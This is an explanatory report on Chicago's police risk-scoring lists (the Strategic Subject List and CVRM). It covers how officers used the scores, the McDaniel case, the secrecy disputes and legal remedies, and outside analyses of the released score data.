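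Some of the pilot's problems were not specific to its version of the model. Commanders had found it hard to use a single list for people who posed a threat and people who were in danger because of their associates or habits, such as drug use or gambling. The developers said newer versions showed each person's risk factors to help officers choose a response. But in 2020 the Chicago Office of Inspector General still recommended that any future system specify whether a person was likely to be a victim, an offender or both.

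### Visits, prosecutions and gang operations

The Chicago Police Department used the scores for prevention mainly through the Custom Notification, a visit by police and outreach workers to someone they judged to be at high risk. They also spoke to the person's close relatives and friends, called "influentials". According to the department, the visitors told the person that he was at very high risk of being shot, or of shooting someone and going to prison for life, that his community wanted to support him, and that social services were available.

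The offer of help came with a threat. Christopher Mallette, who ran the Chicago Violence Reduction Strategy group, described it as "the carrot and the stick" in an interview preserved by the AI Incident Database, an online archive of reports about AI failures. He wanted people to know that they could get help but faced jail if they stepped out of line. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that, under the department's written orders, someone who had received a notification could face harsher charging decisions after a later arrest. This could apply to a person with no convictions.

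A score was only one of several factors that could lead to a visit, according to those orders. Police also used the scores in work that had no social-service component. In the Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution program (T.R.A.P.), police and prosecutors worked together to identify repeat offenders and seek enhanced prosecution and detention. District commanders could use an SSL score as one of ten criteria for including someone. The department also described the SSL as one of four technical components of its Gang Violence Reduction Strategy, which gathered intelligence on gangs and ran operations against selected members and their associates. The Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported that police used scores to identify people for "targeted busts."

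The inspector general's account shows that officers could use the scores in these ways, but not how much difference the scores made. There is no published count of people who entered T.R.A.P. because of a score, or who got a longer sentence after a Custom Notification. In a program with ten criteria, a high score may often have confirmed a choice the commander would have made anyway.

Several senior officers did not know about these other uses. A bureau chief and some district commanders told the inspector general's staff that the models were meant only for Custom Notifications, although the department's directives on T.R.A.P. and the gang strategy also discussed the models.

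### Who could see the scores

All sworn officers could look up scores and tiers on the department's internal dashboards. The scores also appeared in Caboodle, a crime-mapping application. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department did not monitor who looked at the scores or why, and that supervisors had no procedure for checking that officers used them as intended.

From March 2015, officers also used the narrative section of arrest reports to give the person's SSL score or note that there was none. Other agencies with access to the reports could see these scores, but the reports did not explain the scores' dates or meaning.

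Some agencies received scores more directly, although police staff had told the inspector general that none did.

| Recipient | What it received | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Cook County Sheriff's Office | SSL scores, under a data-sharing agreement of July 2015 | A voluntary anti-violence program for people in custody, and anti-violence work in parts of Chicago |
| Cook County State's Attorney's Office | Records that sometimes included defendants' scores or tiers | Not established |
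| Mayor's Office | Daily emails on murders and shootings that, by January 2019, sometimes noted whether a victim or offender had an SSL score | Briefing |

The sheriff's program shows that sharing the scores could protect people, since it offered those in custody help with anger and conflict. The prosecutors' access is more worrying, because a lawyer deciding how severely to charge someone could see a score that mixed the risk of being shot with the risk of being arrested. Staff at outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use the scores, and the police did not track how the agencies used them.

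Rachel Murphy of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois told an Illinois Senate committee in 2018 that prosecutors used the list when considering enhanced charges and that immigration officials used it when deciding applications for legal status. The inspector general confirmed that prosecutors received some scores, but did not name immigration authorities among the recipients.

Officers could also misunderstand the scores. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of people with an SSL score were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3 percent were confirmed gang members. The only training material for command staff dated from Version 3, and two commanders told the inspector general's staff they knew of no formal training.

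Such a mistake could affect how an officer approached someone. At the same 2024 workshop as Hollywood, Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City Police Department and the University of South Carolina warned that an officer who sees a high risk score may be more likely to use force. Andrew Ferguson, who moderated part of the discussion, feared unnecessary force and unconstitutional searches in Chicago. Neither presented data on how often such incidents happened in Chicago.

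### Scores past their date

Nobody recalculated the SSL scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man shot in September 2016 had the same score two years later as before the shooting.

The SSL forecasts covered the next 18 months. The data for the last calculation ended on July 31, 2016, so its forecast period ran out around the end of January 2018. Officers kept consulting the expired forecasts for almost a year after that.

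The 426 names on the pilot list also stayed the same throughout the year that RAND studied. The department introduced new versions between the pilot and August 2016, and the long freeze came after that. Ferguson conflated the two freezes when he said at the workshop that the SSL was never updated during the program.

The inspector general called the scores and tiers "unreliable" because they were updated infrequently and the data contained errors. The office explained in its advisory that it was using the word in its everyday sense, to mean that the scores were not an adequate basis for police work. It did not test their statistical accuracy.

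### Robert McDaniel

Robert McDaniel, a Black man from the Austin neighborhood on Chicago's West Side, is the best-known example of how a visit could affect someone. In the summer of 2013, when he was 22, the police came to tell him he was on the list. He had arrests for marijuana offenses and street gambling but no record of violence. According to Knight Science Journalism's summary of a Chicago Tribune story from that year, Commander Barbara West arrived with a folder on him. She knew his best friend had been killed and told him the same could happen to him.

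The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) gives a longer account, based largely on interviews with McDaniel. It describes a visit from two uniformed officers, a neighbor working with the police, and Charles Perry, a former prisoner who did outreach work. They offered McDaniel help finding a job and getting mental health services, and said that the police would be watching him. Neighbors saw the officers come and go without arresting him, and some began to suspect that he was an informer.

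McDaniel said officers then started hanging around the shop where he worked and questioning his managers about him. On one visit, he said, they had the owner open a safe, found a small amount of marijuana inside and charged McDaniel with possession. He did not fight the charge because he could not afford to.

McDaniel spoke to the Tribune, and later to the makers of *Pre-Crime*, a 2017 German documentary, hoping to clear his name. His neighbors grew more suspicious when they saw the film crew. Some time after the filming, a group of men asked him whether he was a "snitch", and a day or two later a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. McDaniel recalled that someone connected to the gunman later told him a lot of people did not believe his story. In August 2020, two people shot him again in an alley near his home.

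The Verge could not confirm the details of the first shooting. McDaniel did not remember its date, and the police release shooting reports only to people who can give a date and a place. The department declined to comment on his case. Surveillance video of the second shooting shows an ambush, but McDaniel did not go to the police, and his account is the only source for the motive.

McDaniel believes that the list brought about the violence it was supposed to prevent. His account is plausible because in a neighborhood where people punish informers, a police visit can put someone in danger even if the visitors mean well. The newspaper interview and the film may have added to the danger, though he took part in them only because of the visit. But the model had put him on the list because of his ties to people involved in shootings, and those ties might have led to an attack on him without any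 visit. His case therefore does not show whether the forecast caused the violence against him or correctly predicted it.

McDaniel's case also cannot show how common such harm was. To support his description of routine surveillance and searches, The Verge cited the RAND paper's statement that the police considered people on the list "persons of interest". RAND found more contact cards for people on the list but no significant increase in arrests, and it did not measure searches. It estimated that they were slightly less likely to be shot than the comparison group, but the range of uncertainty included a substantial increase. A few attacks like those on McDaniel could have occurred among the 426 people on the list without showing up in the study.

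### Whether better use would have helped

Hollywood judged the models statistically valid but unsuitable for operational use, mostly because a risk score was not enough to base a decision on. People are at risk of being shot for very different reasons, and a score does not identify the reason. The calculations were also slow, while violence often grows out of disputes that escalate quickly. Because Chicago police solved few shootings, a list of people likely to be involved in one was in practice mostly a list of likely victims.

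Many officers nevertheless saw it as what Hollywood called a "bad guy list". A commander had told The Verge for an earlier article, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there." Hollywood said wide discretion in the Chicago and Los Angeles programs had let some officers use the information in ways that did no good or damaged public trust, including harassing residents.

A defender of the scores could argue that police will always have some idea of who is dangerous, and that officers' hunches may be worse than the scores. Work in Philadelphia gives this some support. Jerry Ratcliffe told the 2024 workshop that an algorithm he built with George Kikuchi identified high-risk people significantly better than gun-violence officers and police analysts did. But that comparison was about choosing names, and Chicago's pilot had trouble with what police did after the names were chosen.

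The evidence for visiting people at high risk is stronger than the evidence for Chicago's list. In focused deterrence, police, service providers and community members warn people involved in violence, offer them help and use targeted enforcement as a last resort. Thomas Abt told the workshop that 19 of 24 quasi-experimental tests had found noteworthy reductions in crime. Custom Notifications borrowed much of this approach. But these results can't be applied to the scores, because the programs tested chose people using the knowledge of police and community members, and because, as Saunders and colleagues noted, the studies mostly measured crime in the area rather than tracking individuals.

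During the same years, Chicago also tried responding to risk without police enforcement. In the summer of 2011 it piloted One Summer, which used data to find young people at risk of involvement in violence and offered them jobs and support. University of Chicago researchers ran a controlled study of the program in 2012 and found much better results than RAND found for the list. The contrast suggests that what a city offers people at risk can matter more than how it finds them. The comparison is not direct, because the two programs selected different people, and a summer job might have done less for a man in his twenties with 19 arrests.

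### Why the program ended

The department told the inspector general in August 2019 that it would stop using the models, and did so on November 1. A police spokesman, Luis Agostini, told the Associated Press that the decision followed RAND's review that year. The RAND researchers, who did not have detailed information about the formula, concluded that the program might be able to identify people at higher risk of being shot, but that its scores went out of date quickly and were slow to update.

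The federal grant ended on September 30, and as late as January 2019 the department had no plan for keeping the model running without the grant or the Illinois Institute of Technology.

Other explanations give more weight to politics. The Verge concluded that the list was not worth the bad publicity, and Ferguson considered community organizing essential to ending the programs in Chicago and Los Angeles. Anthony Guglielmi, the department's former spokesman, told The Verge that attention had shifted away from the experiment after the uproar over Laquan McDonald, a Black teenager whom a Chicago officer shot dead in 2014. Interest inside the department may have faded, but in August 2016 it was still promoting Version 5 and planning a sixth version. Public pressure probably made the program harder to defend, but the expiring grant and the unfavorable review better explain when it ended.

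Police continued Custom Notifications after the models were shut down, choosing people by other means. The people they visited could still face harsher charges if they were later arrested. The Chicago Office of Inspector General advised the department to delete the old scores from its databases, tell commanders the program was over, and make sure outside agencies could no longer see the results. On November 21, three weeks after the shutdown, the department said it expected to receive the algorithm from the university the following week.

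## What was kept secret, and the arguments over it

During the seven years the Chicago Police Department used the risk scores, most people with a score did not know they had one and could not correct a mistake in it. The public did not get a full list of inputs until 2017 and never saw the formula. The department had no copy of the model. Its staff sometimes gave reporters and the city's inspector general inaccurate accounts of how the model worked and who used it.

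### Secrecy toward the people scored

Most people could learn of their score only from a police visit, and visits were rare. By May 2016, officers, social workers and community leaders had visited more than 1,300 people at home in three years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. That is about one in every 300 people who had a score.

The department offered no way to appeal. "There's no way for people to challenge being on the list," Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois said in the same article. Papachristos, whose research had inspired the list, said it was much easier to add people than to remove them, as Upturn noted in 2016.

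A mistake could therefore stay in the records for years. ProPublica found 13 people in the department's gang database listed as 118 years old and two listed as 132, and reported that it was almost impossible to get a name removed. Gang affiliation counted toward a Version 5 score, so a man an officer had wrongly recorded as a gang member could have had a higher score and no practical way to correct the score or the gang record. The effect was probably small, because Wernick said gang affiliation had little impact on the score, but a wrong age could have mattered much more.

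Officers could read an explanation of a person's score. The newspaper South Side Weekly, which covered the secrecy dispute in 2017, got screenshots of the police dashboard through a records request. The main tab showed the score beside details such as height, weight and recent arrests. A second tab had graphs explaining how the model had calculated the score.

In 2019 the Chicago Police Department published a spreadsheet of CVRM tiers, organized by Individual Record number. Anyone who had a person's number, not just that person, could look up their tier, the counts behind it, how much each input had contributed, and how many times they had been a shooting victim. The department still did not say how someone could correct an entry.

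### How the public learned about the inputs

The Chicago Tribune reported on the "heat list" in August 2013. Upturn later quoted a Tribune description of the factors, which included a person's rap sheet, parole or warrant status, weapons and drug arrests, and whether any associates had been shot, but Version 1 used only links to homicide victims. The Tribune may have been describing what police analysts considered when they revised the list by hand, though readers would have thought it was describing the formula.

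Journalists then tried to get the formula itself. Brandon Smith asked the police for 11 sets of records in *Algorithm that determines who ends up on the strategic subjects list*, a request filed through the public-records website MuckRock. He wanted the algorithm, a description of every variable, the contracts, the schedule for recalculating scores, and the scores and race of everyone added in the first two years, with names removed if the law required it. He also asked whether the first 5,000 of those people had faced new charges within two years, which would have let outsiders test the forecasts. The police replied with a scanned document, but by June 2017 Smith was suing for the algorithm.

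In May 2016 the police told The New York Times that they would not name the model's 10 variables because the technology was proprietary, though they gave a few examples (Honolulu Star-Advertiser). The next month The Christian Science Monitor reported that there were 11 variables. Outsiders could not check either number.

The Chicago Sun-Times had also asked for the list, and the police had refused. South Side Weekly reported that in February 2017 Illinois Attorney General Lisa Madigan's office found that this refusal violated the state's Freedom of Information Act. The ruling may not have forced the police to publish anything, but it weakened their legal position. Three months later the city released scores for 398,684 people without their names. Ali (2017) reported in *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* that the release followed a legal battle with the Sun-Times.

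That month, the online magazine Cassius printed a police statement that listed all eight inputs to Version 5. The department still would not disclose their weights, according to *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (2017), an Associated Press story published by Fox 32 Chicago.

In June 2017 the Sun-Times, Smith and two other journalists, Jamie Kalven and George Joseph, sued to obtain the algorithm (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2017). An earlier lawsuit by Smith had led to the release of the video of Laquan McDonald's death, and Kalven had won a 2014 ruling that opened closed police misconduct investigations to the public. Whatever the outcome of the new suit, neither the department nor the Illinois Institute of Technology published the formula. Also in June 2017, in another MuckRock request, *Strategic Subject List research and development*, Pierce (2017) asked for the department's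 correspondence with researchers at the institute. The request's public file contains several reminders but no reply or documents.

### A perfect score that the released data could not explain

South Side Weekly found a Black teenager from the North Lawndale neighborhood in the released data with the maximum score of 500, which only 153 people had. He had four drug arrests in four years and had recently been beaten. He had no arrests for violence or guns and had never been shot. The newspaper counted 240 other people marked as gang affiliates who had suffered at least one recent assault and had at least as many drug arrests, but he stood out among them for his maximum score.

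Wernick looked up the teenager in the full data and told the newspaper that the score was high because many of the people arrested with him had been involved in shootings. Wernick explained that the model first calculated a score from each person's own record, then adjusted it for the people arrested with them. The released file didn't show the second step. It also gave only totals for arrests and victimizations, without the dates that determined how much each one counted.

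This omission was serious because the department had stressed people's own records when it introduced Version 5, and its 2017 statement listed eight inputs without mentioning associates. Wernick was partly describing a newer version, since he said he had already dropped gang affiliation, but the perfect score he was explaining came from the released data. Version 5 therefore probably already had a co-arrest adjustment like the one Hollywood described in the CVRM.

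Jonathan Lewin, the deputy chief in charge of the list, nevertheless presented the release as a full disclosure, telling South Side Weekly: "here's the model. Here's how it works. Here are the variables". The 2019 CVRM web page listed six inputs and said the model used only victimization and arrest data. That may have been literally true, because a co-arrest is arrest data. The accompanying spreadsheet counted how often each person's co-arrestees had been involved in violence, but the page did not explain that co-arrestees' records could change a person's tier.

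### What the department did not know

Without the algorithm, police staff could not recalculate a score or test a change to the model. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the university had still not handed over the algorithm by August 2019.

Commanders also had outdated descriptions of the list. Their Version 3 training material still listed co-arrests as an input. General Order G10-01, the department's gang violence strategy, described the list as based on "two degrees of separation" and on violence among a person's associates. The order was in force from January 1, 2016 until February 8, 2019, a month after the CVRM replaced the SSL. The ACLU of Illinois (2025) published a copy among exhibits from a federal lawsuit.

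If Wernick's account of the teenager's score is right, a person's associates still affected the score, although the calculation had changed. These old descriptions would then be more accurate on this point than the official list of eight inputs. The inspector general relied on the published inputs and did not mention the second step, so that office may also have had an incomplete picture of Version 5.

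### Official statements and the record

**Enforcement.** Police spokesman Anthony Guglielmi said in May 2017 that the SSL "is not used for enforcement" and did not establish probable cause for an arrest or even for questioning (Ali). Lewin told South Side Weekly that police used it only for Custom Notifications. But General Order G10-01 listed "Strategic Subject List Membership" as one of ten criteria that commanders would normally use to select people for T.R.A.P., the joint program with prosecutors against repeat offenders. Another criterion was having been the victim of a shooting, which also raised a person's score, so a single gunshot injury could meet two of the ten criteria. The order did not define "membership", though nearly everyone with a recent arrest had a score.

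Special Order S09-11, which governed the dashboard, also allowed officers to use the list as an investigative resource. It stated that being on the list did not count toward reasonable suspicion or probable cause, so Guglielmi was right about the legal basis for an arrest but wrong about enforcement. The order also barred officers from putting scores in arrest reports. The inspector general found that scores had been appearing in those reports since March 2015.

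The department made a stronger claim about the CVRM, stating on its web page that "under no circumstance" did the model enter into enforcement decisions of any kind. No published record shows that a CVRM tier led to an arrest. But a tier could help put someone forward for a Custom Notification, and the department's directive on these visits said that police would pursue "the highest possible charges" if the person was arrested later, according to South Side Weekly.

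Lewin answered that any harsher penalty would be because of the person's own criminal activity, "not because of your score". Suppose the police arrest two men with similar records for carrying a gun, and had visited only one of them beforehand because his score was slightly higher. Under the directive, he faces the highest possible charge, and the other man might not. The law sets the maximum penalty for both, but the police's decision to seek it against one of them depends partly on his score.

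Senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had the scores, but the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office had all received some of them. The inspector general called the staff's statements inaccurate but did not say whether the staff knew that when they made them.

Nobody had updated the scores for ten months when Upturn (2017) wrote, on June 22, 2017, that they were recalculated every day. A Chicago Tribune editorial that Miller quoted in May 2016 had also described the list as "generated daily". The police told Cassius that the university revised the model "on an ongoing basis". Wernick was still changing the model, but officers were not seeing the results.

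Guglielmi said that about 1,400 people were at highest risk, with scores of 480 or more (Ali). In the data the city released, only 285 people had scores that high. The public file left out about 700 people with scores, too few to explain the difference even if all of them had scored 480 or more. Perhaps the 1,400 figure came from another version or another cutoff, but the department's explanation does not fit the scores officers were using.

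### Why critics wanted disclosure

Wernick told South Side Weekly that he had tested the algorithm for racial bias and found that people at the same risk got the same score whatever their race. This is a claim about calibration, and checking it requires each person's score, race and later outcomes. Sheley objected that the public had to take this and other claims on faith: "There's a lot of 'trust me' going on." She had similar doubts about whether the scores affected sentencing and who received social services. She said the ACLU had requested records on who was offered help and who accepted it, without success.

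Sheley also complained that the department answered criticism of one version by saying it had moved on to another. RAND's results for Version 1 came out when Version 5 was in use, and the city published Version 5's inputs when Wernick was already working on the next version. Some delay was unavoidable because outside evaluations take time, but the department could have released each version's inputs and test results when it introduced that version.

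Papachristos wanted disclosure for a different reason. After RAND's study came out, he told Bryan for *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that nobody would know what was working until the police disclosed how people got on the list and what the department did with that information. A fall in shootings among listed people could result from job training, threats of prosecution or a change in who was on the list.

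Officers could also misread a score. It appeared on the dashboard they used to check people they had pulled over, and Sheley worried that this kind of label would affect how they treated someone. Publishing the formula alone would not have prevented that. Better training might have, but the public would have had to know what officers saw to ask for it.

### The department's reasons for secrecy

The claim that the technology was proprietary had some basis. A university can own software that its researchers write with federal money, and Wernick's team later built a similar tool for another city. Illinois law exempts trade secrets from disclosure when their release would cause competitive harm. But in 2016 the department withheld even the names of the inputs, which reveal far less than code. It published those names a year later, and there is no sign that this harmed anyone's business.

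Lewin gave South Side Weekly another reason for the secrecy. He said a gang that knew how the model worked might use public adult arrest records to find and target high-risk rivals. In 2017 he still considered this a credible threat but said the department had weighed it against the value of transparency. Sheley laughed at the argument and urged the department to release the rest.

The weights would have been of little use to a gang. The same weights applied to everyone, so publishing, say, that each weapons arrest adds 10 points would reveal nothing about any particular person. To calculate a rival's score, the gang would also need to know how often he had reported an assault, and the dates of his arrests and victimizations. It might know some of this already, perhaps because its own members had attacked him, but then it would hardly need a score to identify him as an enemy. Lewin had also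 said in WTTW's *Chicago Police Use Algorithm to Predict, Combat Violence* in 2016 that the inputs were the "common sense elements" people would think of around a conference table, in which case keeping them secret protected very little.

A more plausible concern is that people might try to lower their own scores. Some of the Version 5 inputs would have been easier to manipulate than others.

| Input | Could a person keep it low on purpose? |
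|---|---|
| Times the person was a shooting victim | Rarely, because Illinois hospitals must report gunshot wounds |
| Age at latest arrest | No |
| Times the person was a victim of aggravated battery or assault | Yes, by not reporting attacks |
| Arrests for weapons, violence and narcotics | Only by offending less or avoiding arrest |
| Trend in crime involvement | Only by changing the incidents that count toward it |
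| Gang affiliation | Partly, by not admitting membership or showing gang emblems |

The input for assaults is the worrying one, because a victim has a reason not to report an attack if he knows that doing so could raise his score and bring police to his door. This is probably the best argument for secrecy, but it is also an argument against using victims' reports in a system that can lead to harsher charges. Once the department had named the input, the risk of discouraging reports was no longer a reason to withhold the weights.

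Privacy was a good reason to keep names out of the released data, but not to deny people their own scores or keep the weights secret. The department's choices were hard to defend on privacy grounds, because its CVRM spreadsheet linked each person's victimizations to an identifying number, while it kept secret a formula that contained no personal information.

Guglielmi compared the SSL to a credit score, calling it simply a tool that calculates risk (Fox 32 Chicago). The comparison partly helps the department, since credit-scoring companies also keep their formulas secret. But people with an SSL score had none of the protections that federal law gives Americans over their credit reports. Americans can see those reports and dispute errors, and a lender that turns someone down because of a report has to say so.

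### Public fear and poor communication

Hollywood thought some of the fear was unnecessary. He told the 2024 workshop that the CVRM largely predicted victims and that the department never worked out what to do with the results, whereas critics had imagined a system that punished people for future crimes or automated racial discrimination. He thought the limited information about the model and early talk of a "bad guy list" may have contributed to the fear. Some journalists rewrote articles after speaking to RAND researchers.

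The coverage contained errors that better information could have prevented. The Sun-Times found that 20 of the 153 people with the highest score had no arrest for a gun crime or a violent crime, according to the Associated Press. Cassius misreported this finding, claiming that none of the 153 had such an arrest, which made the model look absurd.

But some of the fears were justified. Prosecutors did receive scores, being on the list was a criterion for a prosecution program, and people who received a visit could face harsher charges. The vagueness that Hollywood found in the program's interventions was also a concern, because it left individual officers to decide what a high score meant. Fuller disclosure would have corrected some myths, but it would also have confirmed that the list was used for more than offering social services.

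### What a scored person could demand in law

Illinois presumes that government records are open to the public, according to *Public Body in Violation of FOIA for Withholding Settlement Record* (2025), the Illinois Association of School Boards' summary of a case against Chicago. Anyone whose request is refused can go to court or ask the attorney general's office to review the decision. The state's public records law helped the Sun-Times obtain the scores, but while it gives people a right to copies of records, it doesn't let them correct those records or require that they be told a score exists.

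No judge reviewed a score before the police acted on it. When a court uses a risk score at a bail hearing, the defendant usually has a lawyer who can object to it. A person on Chicago's list might not learn about their score until after an arrest, if at all.

The US Constitution requires fair procedures when the government deprives someone of liberty or property. In Latif v. Holder (2014), a federal court in Oregon applied this rule to the no-fly list and ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on it and why, so that they could respond. Courts in such cases weigh the person's interest against the government's, along with the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards. The risk of error would count against Chicago's list, because the city offered neither notice nor an appeal.

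It is harder to show that a score deprives anyone of something the Constitution protects. People on the no-fly list could not board a plane. But in Paul v. Davis (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against a man whom police had named on a flyer of "active shoplifters" after an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, because damage to his reputation was not enough by itself. Most people on Chicago's list would face the same obstacle, since they could not show that the score had led to anything. Someone who received a Custom Notification and then a harsher charge would have a better case, but only if he could prove the connection, and the department kept few records that would help him.

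The list could also have been challenged under the Illinois Civil Rights Act, which bars local governments from using methods that have a discriminatory effect by race, even without proof of intent. In 2013, a state appeals court allowed residents to sue Chicago under the act over slower responses to 911 calls in Black and Hispanic areas. The city could defend a method by showing that it was necessary for a legitimate purpose, so a challenge to the list would have depended on evidence of its accuracy and effects. The department withheld or never collected much of that evidence. The known lawsuits over the list sought records, and none asked for anyone to be removed from it.

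### Newer law in Illinois and Europe

After the inspector general's report in 2020, the ACLU of Illinois asked the department to be open about the predictive tools it was then using. Similar disputes have continued over other police software. In August 2025 the research group Lucy Parsons Labs sued Chicago's Office of Public Safety Administration for refusing to release any contracts or financial records for a program the police use, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Lucy Parsons Labs Sues City of Chicago for Software Contracts* (2025). The same law firm had represented the journalists who sued for the SSL algorithm.

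The attorney general can still order disclosure. The Illinois Attorney General's *Public Access Opinion 25-010* (2025), a binding decision on a reporter's request to the same city office, held that records about a government employee's resignation or termination are subject to disclosure. But a model's code may now be harder to get than it was in 2017. In Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court let the city withhold the file layout of its parking-ticket database without showing that release would endanger the system. The law's exemption for file layouts also covers software and source listings.

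Recent rules on artificial intelligence do little for someone on a list like Chicago's. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 covers discrimination by employers, and the White House budget office's April 2025 rules bind federal agencies, not city police.

The European Union goes further. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether a person was involved in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

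EU law does not apply in Chicago, but a European police force that copied the SSL could break it. The model automatically processed personal records to forecast, among other things, who would be arrested for a shooting. The law's exception might not apply, because most of the people scored were not suspects in any particular shooting. A detective who checked the score of someone they already had evidence against would come closer to qualifying.

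The police could argue that they did not base their decisions "solely" on profiling, since officers reviewed other information before choosing whom to visit. That is a reasonable defense of the visits, but a weaker one of the scores that the dashboard showed for hundreds of thousands of other people. They could also point out that arrests, unlike personality traits, are recorded events, and that the Act regulates some tools for assessing past criminal behavior as high-risk without banning them. It is therefore uncertain how the ban would apply to a score built from arrest records.

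Tools that predict who will become a victim of crime are also high-risk under the Act. The ban would probably not cover a model like Version 1, which forecast only who would be killed, if the police used it only to protect people.

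## What outside analysts found in the released data

The police never published the formula, but outsiders could estimate much of it from the scores the city released in May 2017. Journalists and researchers found that age affected a person's score most, that being attacked or shot raised it more than most arrests did, and that gang membership barely affected it. They also found that more than half of Chicago's Black men in their twenties had a score. They could not determine from the data whether the scores were accurate.

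### What the file contained

The file has one row for each of 398,684 people and gives their Version 5 scores. According to the City of Chicago, it covers arrest data from August 2012 to July 2016. Besides the score and the eight inputs, the rows include facts the model did not use, such as race, sex, the police district where the person last lived, and when the person was last involved in violence. Researchers have since trained their own test models on the file, as in *FlipTest* (2019).

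Most people in the file scored above the level at which the police said they took notice. Spokesman Anthony Guglielmi said that people "only really come on our radar with scores of 250 and above". Posadas, who quoted the remark, counted 287,404 people above that line.

| Score | People | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 153 | 0.04% |
| 480 or more | 285 | 0.07% |
| 429 or more | About 1,400 | 0.35% |
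| Above 250 | 287,404 | 72% |
| Any score | 398,684 | 100% |

A threshold that includes 72 percent of the people scored does little to help police decide whom to visit. It also had little relation to involvement in violence. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), a paper on auditing secret models, plotted the scores against the file's record of who had been a party to violence. The rate of involvement was nearly flat for scores below 350 and then rose steeply. Chicago magazine reported that only 3.6 percent of the people in the file, or about 14,000, had been a party to violence. A score of 260 was therefore ordinary for someone at fairly low risk, even though it was more than halfway up the scale.

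### How analysts estimated the weights

The New York Times worked backward from the scores with a linear regression, which assumes that a score is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs:

score = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × times shot + b₃ × weapons arrests + …

The method finds the values of b that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and actual scores. Each b is the estimated change in the score when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

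The newspaper estimated that each additional decade of age was associated with a score about 40 points lower. If a man aged 22 at his latest arrest scored 300, a man aged 32 at his latest arrest with the same arrests, victimizations, trend and gang status would be expected to score about 260. Nobody over 30 had a score of 480 or more.

The 4-point drop per year applies to a man's age at his latest arrest, so the age part of his score changed only when the police arrested him again, not on each birthday. If they arrested him three years later, that part would fall by 12 points, while the new arrest might push the total up.

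The newspaper found that being the victim of a shooting, assault or battery raised a person's score far more than arrests for domestic violence, weapons or drugs. It estimated that being shot added about 20 points, which equals the effect of being five years younger. It described victims as much more likely to be involved in future shootings, but a regression on the scores can only show that the model treated them that way.

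Posadas reported that age explained about 89 percent of the variance in scores. Victimization could still have a large weight, because everyone has an age and few people have been shot. Suppose ages in the file have a standard deviation of 12 years and 2 percent of people have one shooting on record. At 4 points a year, differences in age give the scores a standard deviation of 48 points. At 20 points a shooting, differences in victimization give the scores a standard deviation of less than 3 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so age would account for about 300 times as much of it, even though being shot has a large effect on a person's score.

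Posadas concluded that the scores did little more than reflect the well-known finding that people grow out of crime in their thirties. That fairly describes the whole file but is too harsh for the highest scores, because age could explain little about which of thousands of young people received them.

Tan and colleagues tested the official list of inputs by training models to imitate the scores. They used 16 facts about each person, made up of the eight official inputs and eight that the police said they did not use, including race and sex. The models gave weight to the official inputs and none to the others, which is good evidence that the formula did not use race directly. A simple linear model had a typical error of about 17 points on the 500-point scale, and a random forest, which is more flexible, reduced this to 14. So a weighted sum comes close to the real formula for most people.

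A model with a typical error of 17 points can still be badly wrong about a few people. Tan and colleagues found little evidence that the released file lacked any important input, but Wernick told South Side Weekly that it omitted the adjustment for people arrested together. Both could be right if the adjustment greatly changed only a few scores. If it changed only 1,000 people's scores, by 100 points each, it would account for less than 1 point of that typical error.

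### People at the top of the list

The New York Times' 2016 report on the list began with Shaquon Thomas, a rapper first arrested at 13. He survived a shooting at 18 and died in another at 19, in what police called a gang feud. Many people with the highest scores in the released data had much shorter records than Thomas.

The Chicago Sun-Times found that about half of the people at the top of the list had no arrest for illegal gun possession, according to an Associated Press summary published by Fox 32 Chicago. The Sun-Times also found that only 22 percent of the 153 people with a score of 500 were the kind of repeat offender whom Superintendent Eddie Johnson and Mayor Rahm Emanuel blamed for the violence, according to Posadas.

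South Side Weekly found that five people with the maximum score had no arrests for violence or guns and had never been shot. The Sun-Times counted 20 top scorers with no such arrests. If the two papers used the same definitions, the other 15 had been shot, and their scores would make more sense on a list of likely victims than on a list of likely shooters.

One of the five was the North Lawndale teenager whose score Wernick traced to the people arrested with him. The newspaper called him John Doe. Wernick said that drug arrests had the least effect of any input, so John Doe's four drug arrests can't explain his score of 500. Wernick also told the newspaper that the list was meant to pick out people whose own recent involvement in crime was extremely high. John Doe does not fit that description. The score may still have been right about the danger he faced, because Papachristos found that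 shootings cluster among people who are arrested together.

To explain why some people without gun arrests had high scores, Guglielmi said they might be gang members, have been shot or have drug arrests (Fox 32 Chicago). Of these reasons, only having been shot carried much weight in the model.

Johnson had said about 1,400 people drove the city's gun violence, but The New York Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 percent of it in 2016. That is still a large share for 0.35 percent of the people scored.

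### Did the list include people who had never been arrested?

Posadas almost certainly misread the data in reporting that 133,474 people on the list had never been arrested, which Posadas took to contradict the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that everyone with a score had at least one arrest. The file counts only some kinds of arrest. *Chicago Gang Database* (2017), a fact sheet from the Policing in Chicago Research Group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, lists them as violent offenses, unlawful use of a weapon, narcotics and domestic violence. Someone arrested only for shoplifting would therefore have a score but show zero arrests in the file.

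The counts in the two analyses also differ. The research group counted 162,000 people who had scores above 250 and no arrest of the four kinds. That is more than Posadas found in the entire file, so the two must have used different columns or definitions. "Never" is risky in all these analyses because the file might not include arrests made outside Chicago or before the period it covers.

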